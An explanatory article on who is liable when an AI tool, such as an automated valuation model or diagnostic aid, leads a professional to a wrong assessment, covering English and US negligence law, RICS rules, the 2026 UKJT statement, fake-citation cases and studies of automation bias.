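# Who is liable when an AI tool leads a professional to a wrong assessment

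## Who is involved when a tool shapes a professional assessment?

A professional assessment is a judgement that other people act on, such as a surveyor's valuation of a house, a doctor's diagnosis, a lawyer's opinion, an auditor's report or a certificate that a system meets a standard. A qualified person or firm signs it and takes responsibility for it. Software increasingly recommends the answer or drafts the document first. Most of these tools use artificial intelligence (AI), and the companies that sell them tend to disclaim responsibility for the result in their terms. If the assessment is wrong and someone loses money or comes to harm, a court may have to decide who pays.

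An AI system has no legal personality in English law, so nobody can sue or prosecute it (Law Commission, *AI and the Law*, discussion paper, 2025). A claimant has to find a person or company behind the system. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, worries that sometimes there will be no such person or company, and calls this a "liability gap". It also points out that the law already leaves plenty of harm uncompensated, so a gap is not automatically a fault in the law.

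Judges have had few chances to rule on these questions. For English law, the closest guide is a legal statement on liability for AI harms, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge. The statement does not bind courts, but the law firm Mills & Reeve, in *FutureProof* (2026), expects it to influence how judges think.

### One house

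Suppose a borrower wants to buy a house in England, and the lender instructs a surveyor to value it. The surveyor uses a tool, which values the house at £500,000, and signs a valuation for that amount. The lender relies on the valuation and lends £450,000. In fact, the house was worth £400,000 on the valuation date. The borrower later defaults, and the lender sells the house for £340,000.

The surveyor pays £12,000 a year to the vendor, the company that sells the tool. In its terms, the vendor denies that the tool gives professional advice and caps its liability at one year's fees.

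"Worth" here means market value. *Red Book Global Standards*, the valuation rules of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), defines this as roughly the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on the valuation date, both informed and neither under pressure. So the lender thought it was lending 90% of the house's value but was actually lending 112.5%.

The borrower and the house are fictional, but tools of this kind, which surveyors call automated valuation models (AVMs), are common. An AVM estimates a price from comparable sales, past transactions, the property's characteristics, and geographic and economic data. Some follow fixed formulas, and many newer ones use machine learning. RICS considers AVMs most reliable for standard houses with many others like them, and warns that they typically take no account of a property's condition. The data may therefore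 not distinguish a house with failing foundations from its sound neighbours.

### From the developer to the lender

The developer trains the AI model that the tool is built on and supplies it to the vendor, who pays for it under a contract. For house prices, the vendor may well have built its own model, in which case one company is both developer and vendor. The Law Commission lists seven steps that can lie between the model and the finished tool, including preparing the data, fine-tuning the model for a particular task, testing it and monitoring it in use. A different company, possibly in a different country, may carry out each one.

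Vendors who build on the most advanced general-purpose models may get little protection from those models' developers. A lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons says that the developers' terms "frequently disclaim liability for output accuracy", and that vendors may pass the same limits on to their customers. A vendor who can't pass them on may owe its customers more than it can recover from the developer. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls this position the "squeezed middle".

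The vendor gives the surveyor access to the tool in return for the £12,000, again under a contract, which the surveyor should have read. Pullinger and Rowlands' *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), a RICS standard in force since 9 March 2026, requires a firm that wants to buy an AI system for work that matters to its service to first ask the supplier, in writing, about the data behind the system and "the type and extent of the liability" that the supplier accepts. If the supplier won't say, the firm must record the risk. A court may or may not enforce the vendor's terms, but a surveyor who has followed the standard can hardly claim to be surprised by the £12,000 cap.

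Next, the surveyor supplies a signed valuation, for a fee, to the lender, who is the surveyor's client. This is the normal arrangement for a British mortgage. According to SAM Conveyancing's *What is a Mortgage Valuation?*, the lender organises the valuation and the borrower cannot provide one. The contract is the surveyor's terms of engagement, which under the RICS standard must state which parts of the work will involve AI, how the client can seek redress, whether the client can opt out and, if the information is available, how far the firm's professional indemnity insurance covers its use of AI.

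Other people, called relying parties, may act on the valuation without being the surveyor's client. The borrower might see it and decide that the house is worth buying, and an investor might later buy the loan from the lender. They have paid the surveyor nothing and usually have no contract with the surveyor.

In this chain, the developer has a contract with the vendor, the vendor with the surveyor, and the surveyor with the lender. The lender has no contract with the vendor, even though the error was in the vendor's figure.

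Real chains can be shorter. In January 2026 LSL, a British property services group, announced that its surveying firm e.surv had signed its first contract for an automated valuation model (AVM), with one of the country's largest banking groups (LSL, 2026). E.surv also sells remote and physical valuations, so it can be a bank's vendor on one house and its surveyor on the next. Chains can also be longer. The Law Commission imagines a healthcare provider that commissions a diagnostic tool. One company fine-tunes a developer's model, a specialist firm helps prepare the data, a third business writes the surrounding software, and the provider's own staff use the result on patients. The provider very likely owes the patient a duty of care, but it may have used the tool as intended and done nothing careless. It is unclear whether the others owe the patient anything. The provider can switch the tool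 off but had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data had no contact with the patient but may have greatly influenced the diagnosis.

### How much the tool does

The surveyor's part in all this can be large or small, and there are roughly three degrees of automation.

Sometimes the tool only informs the professional. The surveyor visits the house, looks at recent sales, checks the tool's figure against them and reaches a view. In other cases the tool drafts the assessment and the professional signs it, as in the example. In one version, which mortgage lenders call a desktop valuation, a surveyor reviews an AVM's figure and sends the lender a report. The tool can also give its assessment directly to the user, as when a lender uses an AVM's figure without involving a surveyor.

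Lenders are doing more of this last kind. PwC (2026) surveyed 11 of the 20 largest residential mortgage lenders in the UK and found that they relied on an AVM for 23% of new loans to owner-occupiers, up from 11% in 2022, and for 43% of remortgages, but for only 3% of new buy-to-let loans. MoneyAge's *Half of UTB's bridging loan valuations now automated* reports that AVMs have supplied 52% of the valuations for bridging loans (short-term loans against property) at United Trust Bank, a smaller lender, since the start of 2026. RICS says that for lending decisions an AVM should support a valuation and never replace it. It has an interest in saying so, because its members earn their living from valuations, but lenders are cautious too. They don't rely on AVMs for unusual properties or for loans above a set share of the property's value. A lender has good reason to want a surveyor's signature on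 the valuation for a 90% loan.

A valuer's signature changes the legal status of a figure from an automated valuation model (AVM). Under the Red Book, the figure counts as a written valuation only once a valuer has applied professional judgement to it. The International Valuation Standards Council's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft Red Line* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining an AVM as a model that runs without a valuer's judgement on its inputs or outputs. A lender who uses the raw figure therefore has no surveyor to sue, though it probably has a contract with the vendor. On Pinsent Masons' reading of the UKJT statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable for what the system does on its own.

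In practice, the distinction between signing and not signing can be unclear. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that a firm producing outputs in bulk need not examine each one, but it must check random samples and remains accountable for every output, including those nobody looked at. For valuations, this approach is hard to reconcile with the Red Book's requirement for a valuer's judgement, and a firm that relied on sampling alone would be taking a risk.

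### Routes to liability

Someone who has lost out through a wrong assessment has several ways to go after the people in the chain.

Where the parties have a contract, liability depends first on what they promised each other, such as how well the tool must perform, who covers whose losses, and the most that either side will pay. The UKJT expects contracts to settle most questions of liability between businesses in an AI supply chain. Where no contract governs, it expects negligence to be the main basis for claims. Negligence is liability for carelessness, and it can apply even if the claimant has never dealt with the defendant.

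Product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. In the UK, it falls under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implements the original EU directive. The Act covers death, injury and damage to private property, and the UKJT thinks it generally applies to AI only when the AI is built into a physical product, such as a vehicle. The EU has since replaced that directive with one that treats software as a product. In the United States, the rules vary by state. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a claimant in Florida can rely on strict liability, negligence or breach of warranty, while Indiana does not allow claims for breach of an implied warranty.

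Consumer-protection law covers misleading sales claims and unfair terms. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned vendors about exaggerated claims that their AI is accurate or unbiased. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer. The mortgage lender in the example is not a consumer, so consumer-protection law offers it little help, though it might help a home buyer who consulted a valuation tool directly.

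Professional discipline is mainly meant to uphold the profession's standards, not to compensate the victim, so RICS can take action against a surveyor who breaks its rules even if the client lost nothing. Disciplinary and legal proceedings still influence each other. RICS says that it will take its own standards into account in a disciplinary case, and that a judge is likely to do the same in a legal one. A single mistake can also lead to several proceedings at once. The Law Commission says that a lawyer in England who files a document full of cases made up by an AI system will almost certainly have broken professional rules, and may also face a negligence claim and even punishment for contempt of court.

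When RICS calls a firm "accountable" for an output, it means that the firm must answer to RICS, which doesn't necessarily mean that a court would order the firm to pay. Moral responsibility is separate from both. A vendor that overstates its tool's accuracy behaves badly whether or not any particular lender can sue it. A court can also order a blameless party to pay. The UKJT's example is an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, using an outside company's diagnostic tool. English law does not let the trust delegate its duty to keep patients safe, so the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken every reasonable step. It would then have to try to recover money from the developer.

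### Negligence and purely financial loss

A claimant in negligence in English law has to establish four things.

1. Duty. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect that person from that kind of loss.
2. Breach. The defendant fell below the standard of care. For a professional, this is usually the care that a competent member of the profession would take.
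3. Causation. The breach caused the loss. Usually this means that the loss would not have happened but for the breach.
4. Loss. The claimant suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates, and the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it.

The lender can easily establish that the surveyor owed it a duty of care, so the argument will be about whether a competent surveyor would have signed the valuation. The lender must also show that it would have lent less, or nothing, if the valuation had been careful. A duty is harder to establish in a claim against the vendor. Proving breach and causation could also be expensive, since the lender may need experts to work out why the tool produced £500,000, and the vendor may treat the details of its model as a trade secret.

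Even a claimant who proves carelessness and causation may not recover all their losses. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), a woman had asked her doctors' practice whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and her doctor negligently led her to believe that she did not. She later had a son with haemophilia and, unrelatedly, autism. If she had known she was a carrier, she would have had the pregnancy tested and ended it, so she would not have faced the costs of either condition but for the mistake. The UK Supreme Court awarded her only the costs of the haemophilia, because that was the risk the advice was about. Courts had developed this principle largely in cases about negligent valuers.

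Anyone whose loss is only financial faces a further obstacle. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In English law it is "normally irrecoverable" in negligence, according to the Supreme Court's summary of *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance* (2024). In that case, a careless van driver hit a car that Lorna Armstead had hired. Under her hire agreement she owed the hire company £1,560 for the time the car was off the road, and she claimed that sum from the driver's insurer. She won because her loss followed from damage to a car in her possession, so it was not pure economic loss.

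The law treats financial loss so differently from physical harm partly because financial loss has no natural limit. A van can hit only what is in front of it, but a wrong figure can pass from one person to the next and cost money to people the defendant had never heard of. English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to a group with no clear boundary. Businesses can also bargain for protection in advance, which a pedestrian can't do with every passing driver.

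The rule has an exception. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that a claimant can recover purely financial loss from a defendant who has assumed responsibility towards them, even without a contract between them.

The same kind of software error can therefore have different legal results. If a tool misses a tumour and the doctor misses it too, the patient is injured, and their lost earnings result from that injury. If a tool overvalues a house, the lender's loss is purely economic, because nobody is hurt and the house is undamaged. The lender can still claim against the surveyor, who agreed to value the house for it and took a fee. The tool's vendor made no agreement with the lender, so the lender would have to persuade a court that the vendor had still assumed responsibility towards it.

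## When is a professional negligent for relying on a tool?

A valuation can be wrong without being negligent, because careful people sometimes make mistakes. To win a negligence claim, the lender in the example has to show that the surveyor did less with the tool's £500,000 figure than a competent surveyor would have done.

### The test in England and the United States

The English test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured both his hips. Some doctors gave relaxants routinely, while others avoided them because they carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent just because other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. Courts now apply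 the same test to other professions.

On its own, *Bolam* would let a profession set its own standard, however low. In *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority* (1998), the House of Lords added the requirement that the professional opinion withstand logical analysis, which Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* calls "an important control". The Lords drew partly on *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), a Hong Kong case in which a mortgage lender's solicitors handed over the loan in return for another solicitor's promise to send the title documents. The other solicitor disappeared with the money. Nearly every solicitor in Hong Kong did business this way, but the Privy Council still found the lender's solicitors negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

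Proving that many other surveyors sign a tool's figures without checking them won't be enough to clear a surveyor of negligence. But judges seldom overrule a profession's common practice, and someone who has followed a respectable practice is usually not found negligent.

In most US states, the test is whether the professional showed the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession in the same circumstances. Expert witnesses usually have to explain to a jury what that involves. Some states protect minority practice much as *Bolam* does. In Pennsylvania, for instance, a doctor can defend a treatment by showing that a considerable number of respected practitioners would have chosen it.

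American courts have occasionally found people negligent even though they followed the usual practice of their trade or profession. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm off the east coast, and a federal appeals court held the owner of the tugs liable because they had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, although the industry had no general practice of fitting them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". In *Helling v Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple glaucoma test that the profession reserved for older patients. Few courts have followed *Helling*, and a profession's usual practice still counts for a great deal in American medical cases.

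### The Legal Statement of July 2026

The Law Gazette reports that when the UKJT published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in July 2026, it saw no sign that anyone had yet applied the law of negligence to an AI failure. The statement is an attempt to predict how the courts will decide such cases.

English courts must follow Acts of Parliament and the decisions of higher courts, but they need not follow the taskforce's statement, even though the taskforce is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the country's most senior civil judge. The statement did not arise from a lawsuit, so the taskforce had no evidence to weigh and nobody can appeal. Its drafters say they set out the law as it is and "deliberately avoided" saying what it should be. Even so, Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce as saying that English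 judges "adopted directly" its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

The statement's optimism warrants some caution, because the taskforce was unlikely to announce that English law can't cope with AI. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that advised the drafters, describes the taskforce's job in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* as promoting the use of English law for technology.

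According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), professionals owe the same duty of reasonable skill and care when they use AI as when they use any other tool. This account is fairly conventional, which makes it more believable. A court will need expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done, and will look at any guidance from regulators. The taskforce calls the question "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", so a ruling about a radiologist may not help a surveyor much.

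A contract can require more than reasonable care. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) points out that a contract might name the AI system to be used or set an accuracy threshold. A professional who misses that threshold has broken the contract, however careful they were.

### From choosing the tool to telling the client

A professional can be negligent before the tool has produced anything. One of the taskforce's examples is failing to look into an AI system before using it on client work, "particularly if the system is new, innovative, or from an untested provider". The professional should also ensure that someone has tested the system enough for the task. For a surveyor, the vendor's own test results might be enough if they cover the right kind of property, since good results on suburban semi-detached houses are weak evidence of how the tool performs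 on converted chapels.

The professional also has to understand what the tool can't do. The taskforce expects them to be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how it works. Clyde & Co add that someone who doesn't understand a tool will have trouble arguing that they used it with reasonable skill. A surveyor should know that an AVM probably takes no account of the property's condition, but isn't expected to explain its mathematics. If the vendor's documents warn that the AVM ignores condition, the warning helps the lender's case against the surveyor, who could have read it.

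A professional can misuse a tool by entering wrong data or confidential information. If a surveyor types in 140 square metres for a house of 104, the tool may work perfectly and still produce a figure that is far too high, and the surveyor can hardly blame the vendor for this ordinary slip. The taskforce thinks a solicitor who puts a client's confidential information into an insecure AI system is "highly likely" to have breached their duty, but the client's loss then comes from the leak rather than a wrong assessment.

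Most claims will probably be about whether the professional checked the output adequately. The taskforce says that a professional who doesn't oversee a system's outputs is likely to be negligent, and that oversight may include looking for errors and bias. How much checking is enough depends partly on how easy it is, and in legal research it is very easy. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court pointed out that anyone can look up a case on the National Archives website, and treated relying on AI research as no different from relying on a trainee's work or an internet search.

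Asking the tool again doesn't count as checking its answer. In the American case of *Mata v Avianca* (2023), a court ordered a lawyer to produce the cases he had cited, and he asked ChatGPT to summarise them. The Law Gazette reports a similar, later case at Pinsent Masons, one of the law firms whose views on AI liability appear earlier. When a judge queried a citation, a junior associate replied with a second AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate.

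No public database records what a house is really worth. A surveyor can compare the tool's figure with recent sales and visit the property, and a radiologist can look at the scan again, but both are then weighing their own judgement against the tool's output. The next section discusses how well people do this.

If the professional does all this properly and the output is still wrong, Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, so there was no breach and the claim fails. The injured person would then have to pursue the vendor or developer, or someone who is liable without being careless, such as an NHS trust. If there is nobody like that, the injured person bears the loss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's phrase for this, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

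Finally, the professional should tell the client about the tool. Failing to do so may be a breach of duty, but that failure alone will rarely have caused the loss. A lender who didn't know about the automated valuation model would have to show that it would have refused the valuation or insisted on a visit if it had known. Disclosure also gives the professional little protection, because agreeing to the use of a tool doesn't mean agreeing to careless use of it.

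### How the surveyors' rules feed the standard of care

Judges don't know how to value houses, so they rely on experts, and experts rely heavily on their profession's own rules. The RICS standard on AI is likely to be the first document a lender's expert consults. It covers any output with a "material impact" on the service, including output that forms a significant part of an opinion, so it would plainly cover a figure from an automated valuation model.

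Before using such a system, a firm must record in writing why AI is the most appropriate tool, after considering the alternatives and the risk of error. It must keep a register of the systems it uses and review its AI risks at least quarterly. It must also record how far the system has been tested in practice.

The requirement that matters most in a negligence claim is a written decision about whether the output is reliable. The decision must state the assumptions behind it, any concerns about the output or the underlying data, the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce them, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A qualified, named surveyor must write or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for using the output. If the surveyor decides the output is not reliable enough, the firm must tell the client so in writing.

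Clients can ask to see information about these decisions, and a lender that is suing certainly will. If no decision exists, it will look as though nobody exercised judgement. A decision that records no concerns about an automated valuation model that ignores a property's condition might be even worse for the surveyor. A thoughtful record made at the time is probably the surveyor's best defence.

A firm can break the rules without being negligent. Pullinger and Rowlands also require firms to ask suppliers about an AI system's environmental impact. A firm that forgot to ask would have broken a RICS rule, but the omission could not have made the house look more valuable than it was. Following the rules doesn't guarantee that a firm won't be found negligent, either. Ward (2026) notes in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that the standard leaves out technical detail. A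 court could not use it to determine how many comparable sales a surveyor should have looked at.

The rules weaken one possible defence. RICS admits that its members' knowledge of AI is uneven, so a surveyor might argue under *Bolam* that many competent colleagues also sign without recording any decision. But that practice has broken mandatory rules since March 2026, and it would be hard to persuade a judge that surveyors who ignore them are a responsible body of opinion.

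RICS holds the firm accountable even when the vendor made the error, because RICS regulates surveyors and has no authority over software companies. If accountability passed to the vendor along with the work, a firm could escape regulation by buying software. Solicitors in England are likewise accountable under their code of conduct for work that others do on their behalf. Marshall Dennehey's *Legal Updates for Lawyers' Professional Liability* (2026) quotes an American court's reminder that a lawyer who delegates to AI "remains responsible for the work product". A vendor might promise to cover a firm's losses, but the firm must still face any disciplinary hearing itself. The firm isn't automatically guilty, but it does have to explain how it chose and checked the tool.

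### Can it be negligent not to use AI?

The taskforce thinks a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the taskforce's three examples. A radiologist fails to use a system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and could have been obtained at a reasonable cost. An auditor fails to use AI to look for fraud in a business with too many similar transactions for people to review in practice. A solicitor fails to advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.

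These examples are narrower than some of the headlines about them. The radiologist's tool is both excellent and affordable, the auditor has no human alternative, and the solicitor only had to mention the option. Hughes-Williams and Brain recall that in a March 2024 speech, Vos had already predicted claims over failure to use AI.

Still, in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) calls the draft's radiologist example possibly "overly simplistic". It argues that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent, because a tool will become the required standard only after clinical guidelines recommend it, bodies such as the medical royal colleges endorse it, and large studies show its benefit. APIL's caution is more persuasive because its members earn their living by suing on behalf of injured people, and so had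 reason to welcome a new kind of claim.

*Bolam* gives a good deal of protection to a radiologist who holds off using a tool because the hospital hasn't finished testing it. There is no breach as long as a responsible body of radiologists also works without the tool and can give sensible reasons. A court must also judge the decision by what people knew at the time, so a study published in 2028 can't make a decision in 2026 negligent. This protection reduces the risk that the law will punish radiologists for taking the care that the taskforce asks of anyone choosing a tool.

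Under *Bolitho*, the protection lasts only while there is a logical reason for not using the tool. Having tried it and found that it missed too many tumours in the department's own patients is a logical reason, but a general policy of not using AI isn't, and that policy will be harder to defend each year as the evidence for good tools builds up. The position of small firms is less certain. Hughes-Williams and Brain say it is unclear how a standard that includes AI will develop when firms differ so much in resources and support. The taskforce would compare a professional with others of similar rank and specialism, which helps a little. A hospital radiologist probably doesn't control the budget, so a complaint about missing software is more naturally made against the trust.

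An American court that followed *The T.J. Hooper* could require professionals to use a tool sooner, because it wouldn't have to wait for the profession to adopt it. For now, a professional in either country who has looked at a tool and recorded a good reason for not using it seems to face little risk of liability for that decision.

### What has happened to people who signed

Lawyers have supplied most of the examples so far, because opposing lawyers and judges look up their citations.

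*Ayinde* dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister cited five cases that did not exist in a claim against a London council over temporary housing. She denied using AI to write the document. Ritchie J, who heard the case first, ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each for wasted legal costs. He was sure she had behaved improperly and unreasonably, but less sure she had been negligent, because he could not tell whether she had used AI. He thought using it without checking would have been negligent.

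The High Court then considered whether to punish her for contempt of court, which requires more than carelessness. It found grounds to start proceedings but chose not to, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator. It also referred the law centre's solicitor, who had trusted the barrister and not checked her citations. The court wanted the regulator to examine how he had satisfied himself that she was competent, and what he did once the council warned him that the cases didn't exist. A professional who had trusted a tool could expect much the same questions.

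In the second case, a man suing two financial companies for £89.4 million did his own legal research using AI, and his solicitor used the research without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One was a fake decision attributed to the judge handling the application. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, but called his failure to check "lamentable" and referred him to his regulator too.

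Neither case is a negligence judgment in favour of a client. The referrals are disciplinary, and the £2,000 wasted costs orders compensate the opponent for unnecessary legal costs. Those orders come closest to negligence, because a court can make them against a lawyer who was merely negligent. Discipline is also more forgiving of inexperience, which counted in the trainee's favour, whereas English negligence law generally holds a beginner to the standard of the job they are doing.

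American courts have mostly imposed penalties as well. Loudon (2026) reports that a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm to pay $2,500 to a state fund that protects clients, over a brief with fabricated citations that he admitted he had not verified. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that a Michigan lawyer who relied on invented precedents failed to win a new trial for a patient suing a hospital. The lawyer must also pay damages and expenses, in an amount the trial court will set.

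The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which the court threw out the offending documents and entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client. That client might have a real negligence claim against the lawyer, but it would have to show that the defence it lost had merit.

The best-known case outside the courts involves the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, which Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired in December 2024 to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for jobseekers. Deloitte's report cited academic works that did not exist and, according to Fortune (2025), included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Letters released by the department (2025) show that it had approved AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had also used generative AI to format citations and summarise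 a legal case. Deloitte accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors.

The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because the contract tied that payment to a report that met professional quality standards. It also noted that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte corrected the report, stood by its findings and recommendations, and repaid the money. CFO Dive reported that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000, so the refund was a little over a fifth of that. No court ruled on whether Deloitte had been negligent, and the department didn't need a ruling because it was seeking a partial refund, not compensation for acting on bad advice.

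### The surveyor's position

English courts accept that competent valuers can differ, so they first ask whether a valuation falls outside an acceptable margin around the true value. In *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis* (2010), the judge suggested a margin of about 5% either way for a standard house, 10% for a one-off property, and 15% or more for a property with exceptional features. For a house worth £400,000, even a 15% margin would reach only £460,000, so the surveyor's figure of £500,000 is well outside it.

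The Court of Appeal held in *Merivale Moore v Strutt & Parker* (1999) that a figure outside the margin is necessary for liability but not sufficient, so the lender must also show that the surveyor's work fell below a competent standard. This should be easy if the surveyor glanced at the tool's figure and signed, and often even if the surveyor did a bit more, because most of the evidence that the house was worth £400,000 will come from sales that had already taken place. The lender's expert will ask why the surveyor did not find them.

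The surveyor would have a better defence if the problem were in the foundations. Suppose the lender had ordered a desktop valuation, and the surveyor checked the figure against good comparable sales and stated clearly that the valuation assumed the building was sound. A competent surveyor who never visited the house might have signed the same report. The lender could reply that a competent surveyor would not have valued the house for a 90% loan without seeing it, and expert witnesses would have to argue that point.

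The margin can also protect a surveyor who didn't check the valuation. If the tool had produced £415,000, the surveyor could have signed without reading it and still not been liable to the lender in negligence, because the figure was within 5% of the true value. RICS could still discipline the surveyor for signing without reading.

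## Can professionals catch a tool's mistakes, and whom do jurors blame?

Judges and regulators expect professionals to check what a tool produces. That is fair only if a competent person who checks will usually notice a mistake. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers can give a doctor a case with a known answer, along with wrong advice.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

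In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade that the researchers had set themselves, but the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, so that the radiologists would trust them, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

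*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. So when the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the scans, though they could see the scans themselves.

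This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Someone who has seen a tool get ten scans right has good reason to expect the eleventh to be right too, and a suggestion that arrives before they have made up their own mind can become their starting point. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, so a surveyor checking a price is probably worse placed than a solicitor checking a citation. The same review reports that showing users a tool's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more.

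A hospital would probably not keep a tool that got 30% of its grades wrong, so the experiment measured how people respond to bad advice, not how often they receive it. Experience may also protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

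A radiologist accused of negligence could point out that most colleagues would have made the same mistake, though after *Bolitho* that might not be enough in an English court.

### Doctors using language models

A radiologist in 2023 saw only a suggested grade. A language model writes a fluent explanation, and perhaps cites sources.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's real suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

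The doctors with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, and half the suggestions in the second group were sound. Reading a wrong suggestion therefore probably lowered a doctor's score by more than 14 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but training staff clearly isn't enough to solve the problem.

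*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that cites its sources. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Everyone answered alone first, so the comparison was not randomised, and some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice.

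The 23 abandoned answers are the ones that could lead to lawsuits. When the doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These are small numbers, and the misleading citations may have come with the harder questions. Still, these doctors had looked at the sources, as the High Court tells lawyers to do. Deciding whether a source supports a conclusion takes judgement, and a careful person can get it wrong without being negligent.

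Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some without. Their median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have ignored a lot of correct advice.

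There is some evidence that the problem is less serious in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help. The two sets were barely distinguishable in statistical analysis, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying from the chatbot. But a doctor who ignored the chatbot would also have written ordinary notes, and the comparison doesn't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

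### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A better tool makes fewer mistakes, but its user may catch a smaller share of them, partly because people are bad at spotting things they seldom see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

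Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same pattern among specialists. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a single sitting and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. The study also tested the search for rare cancers, not rare software errors, though a reviewer of a good tool is also looking for something rare.

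People are more careful after a recent failure, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, whose finished work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. They often felt highly confident about work whose defects they had missed.

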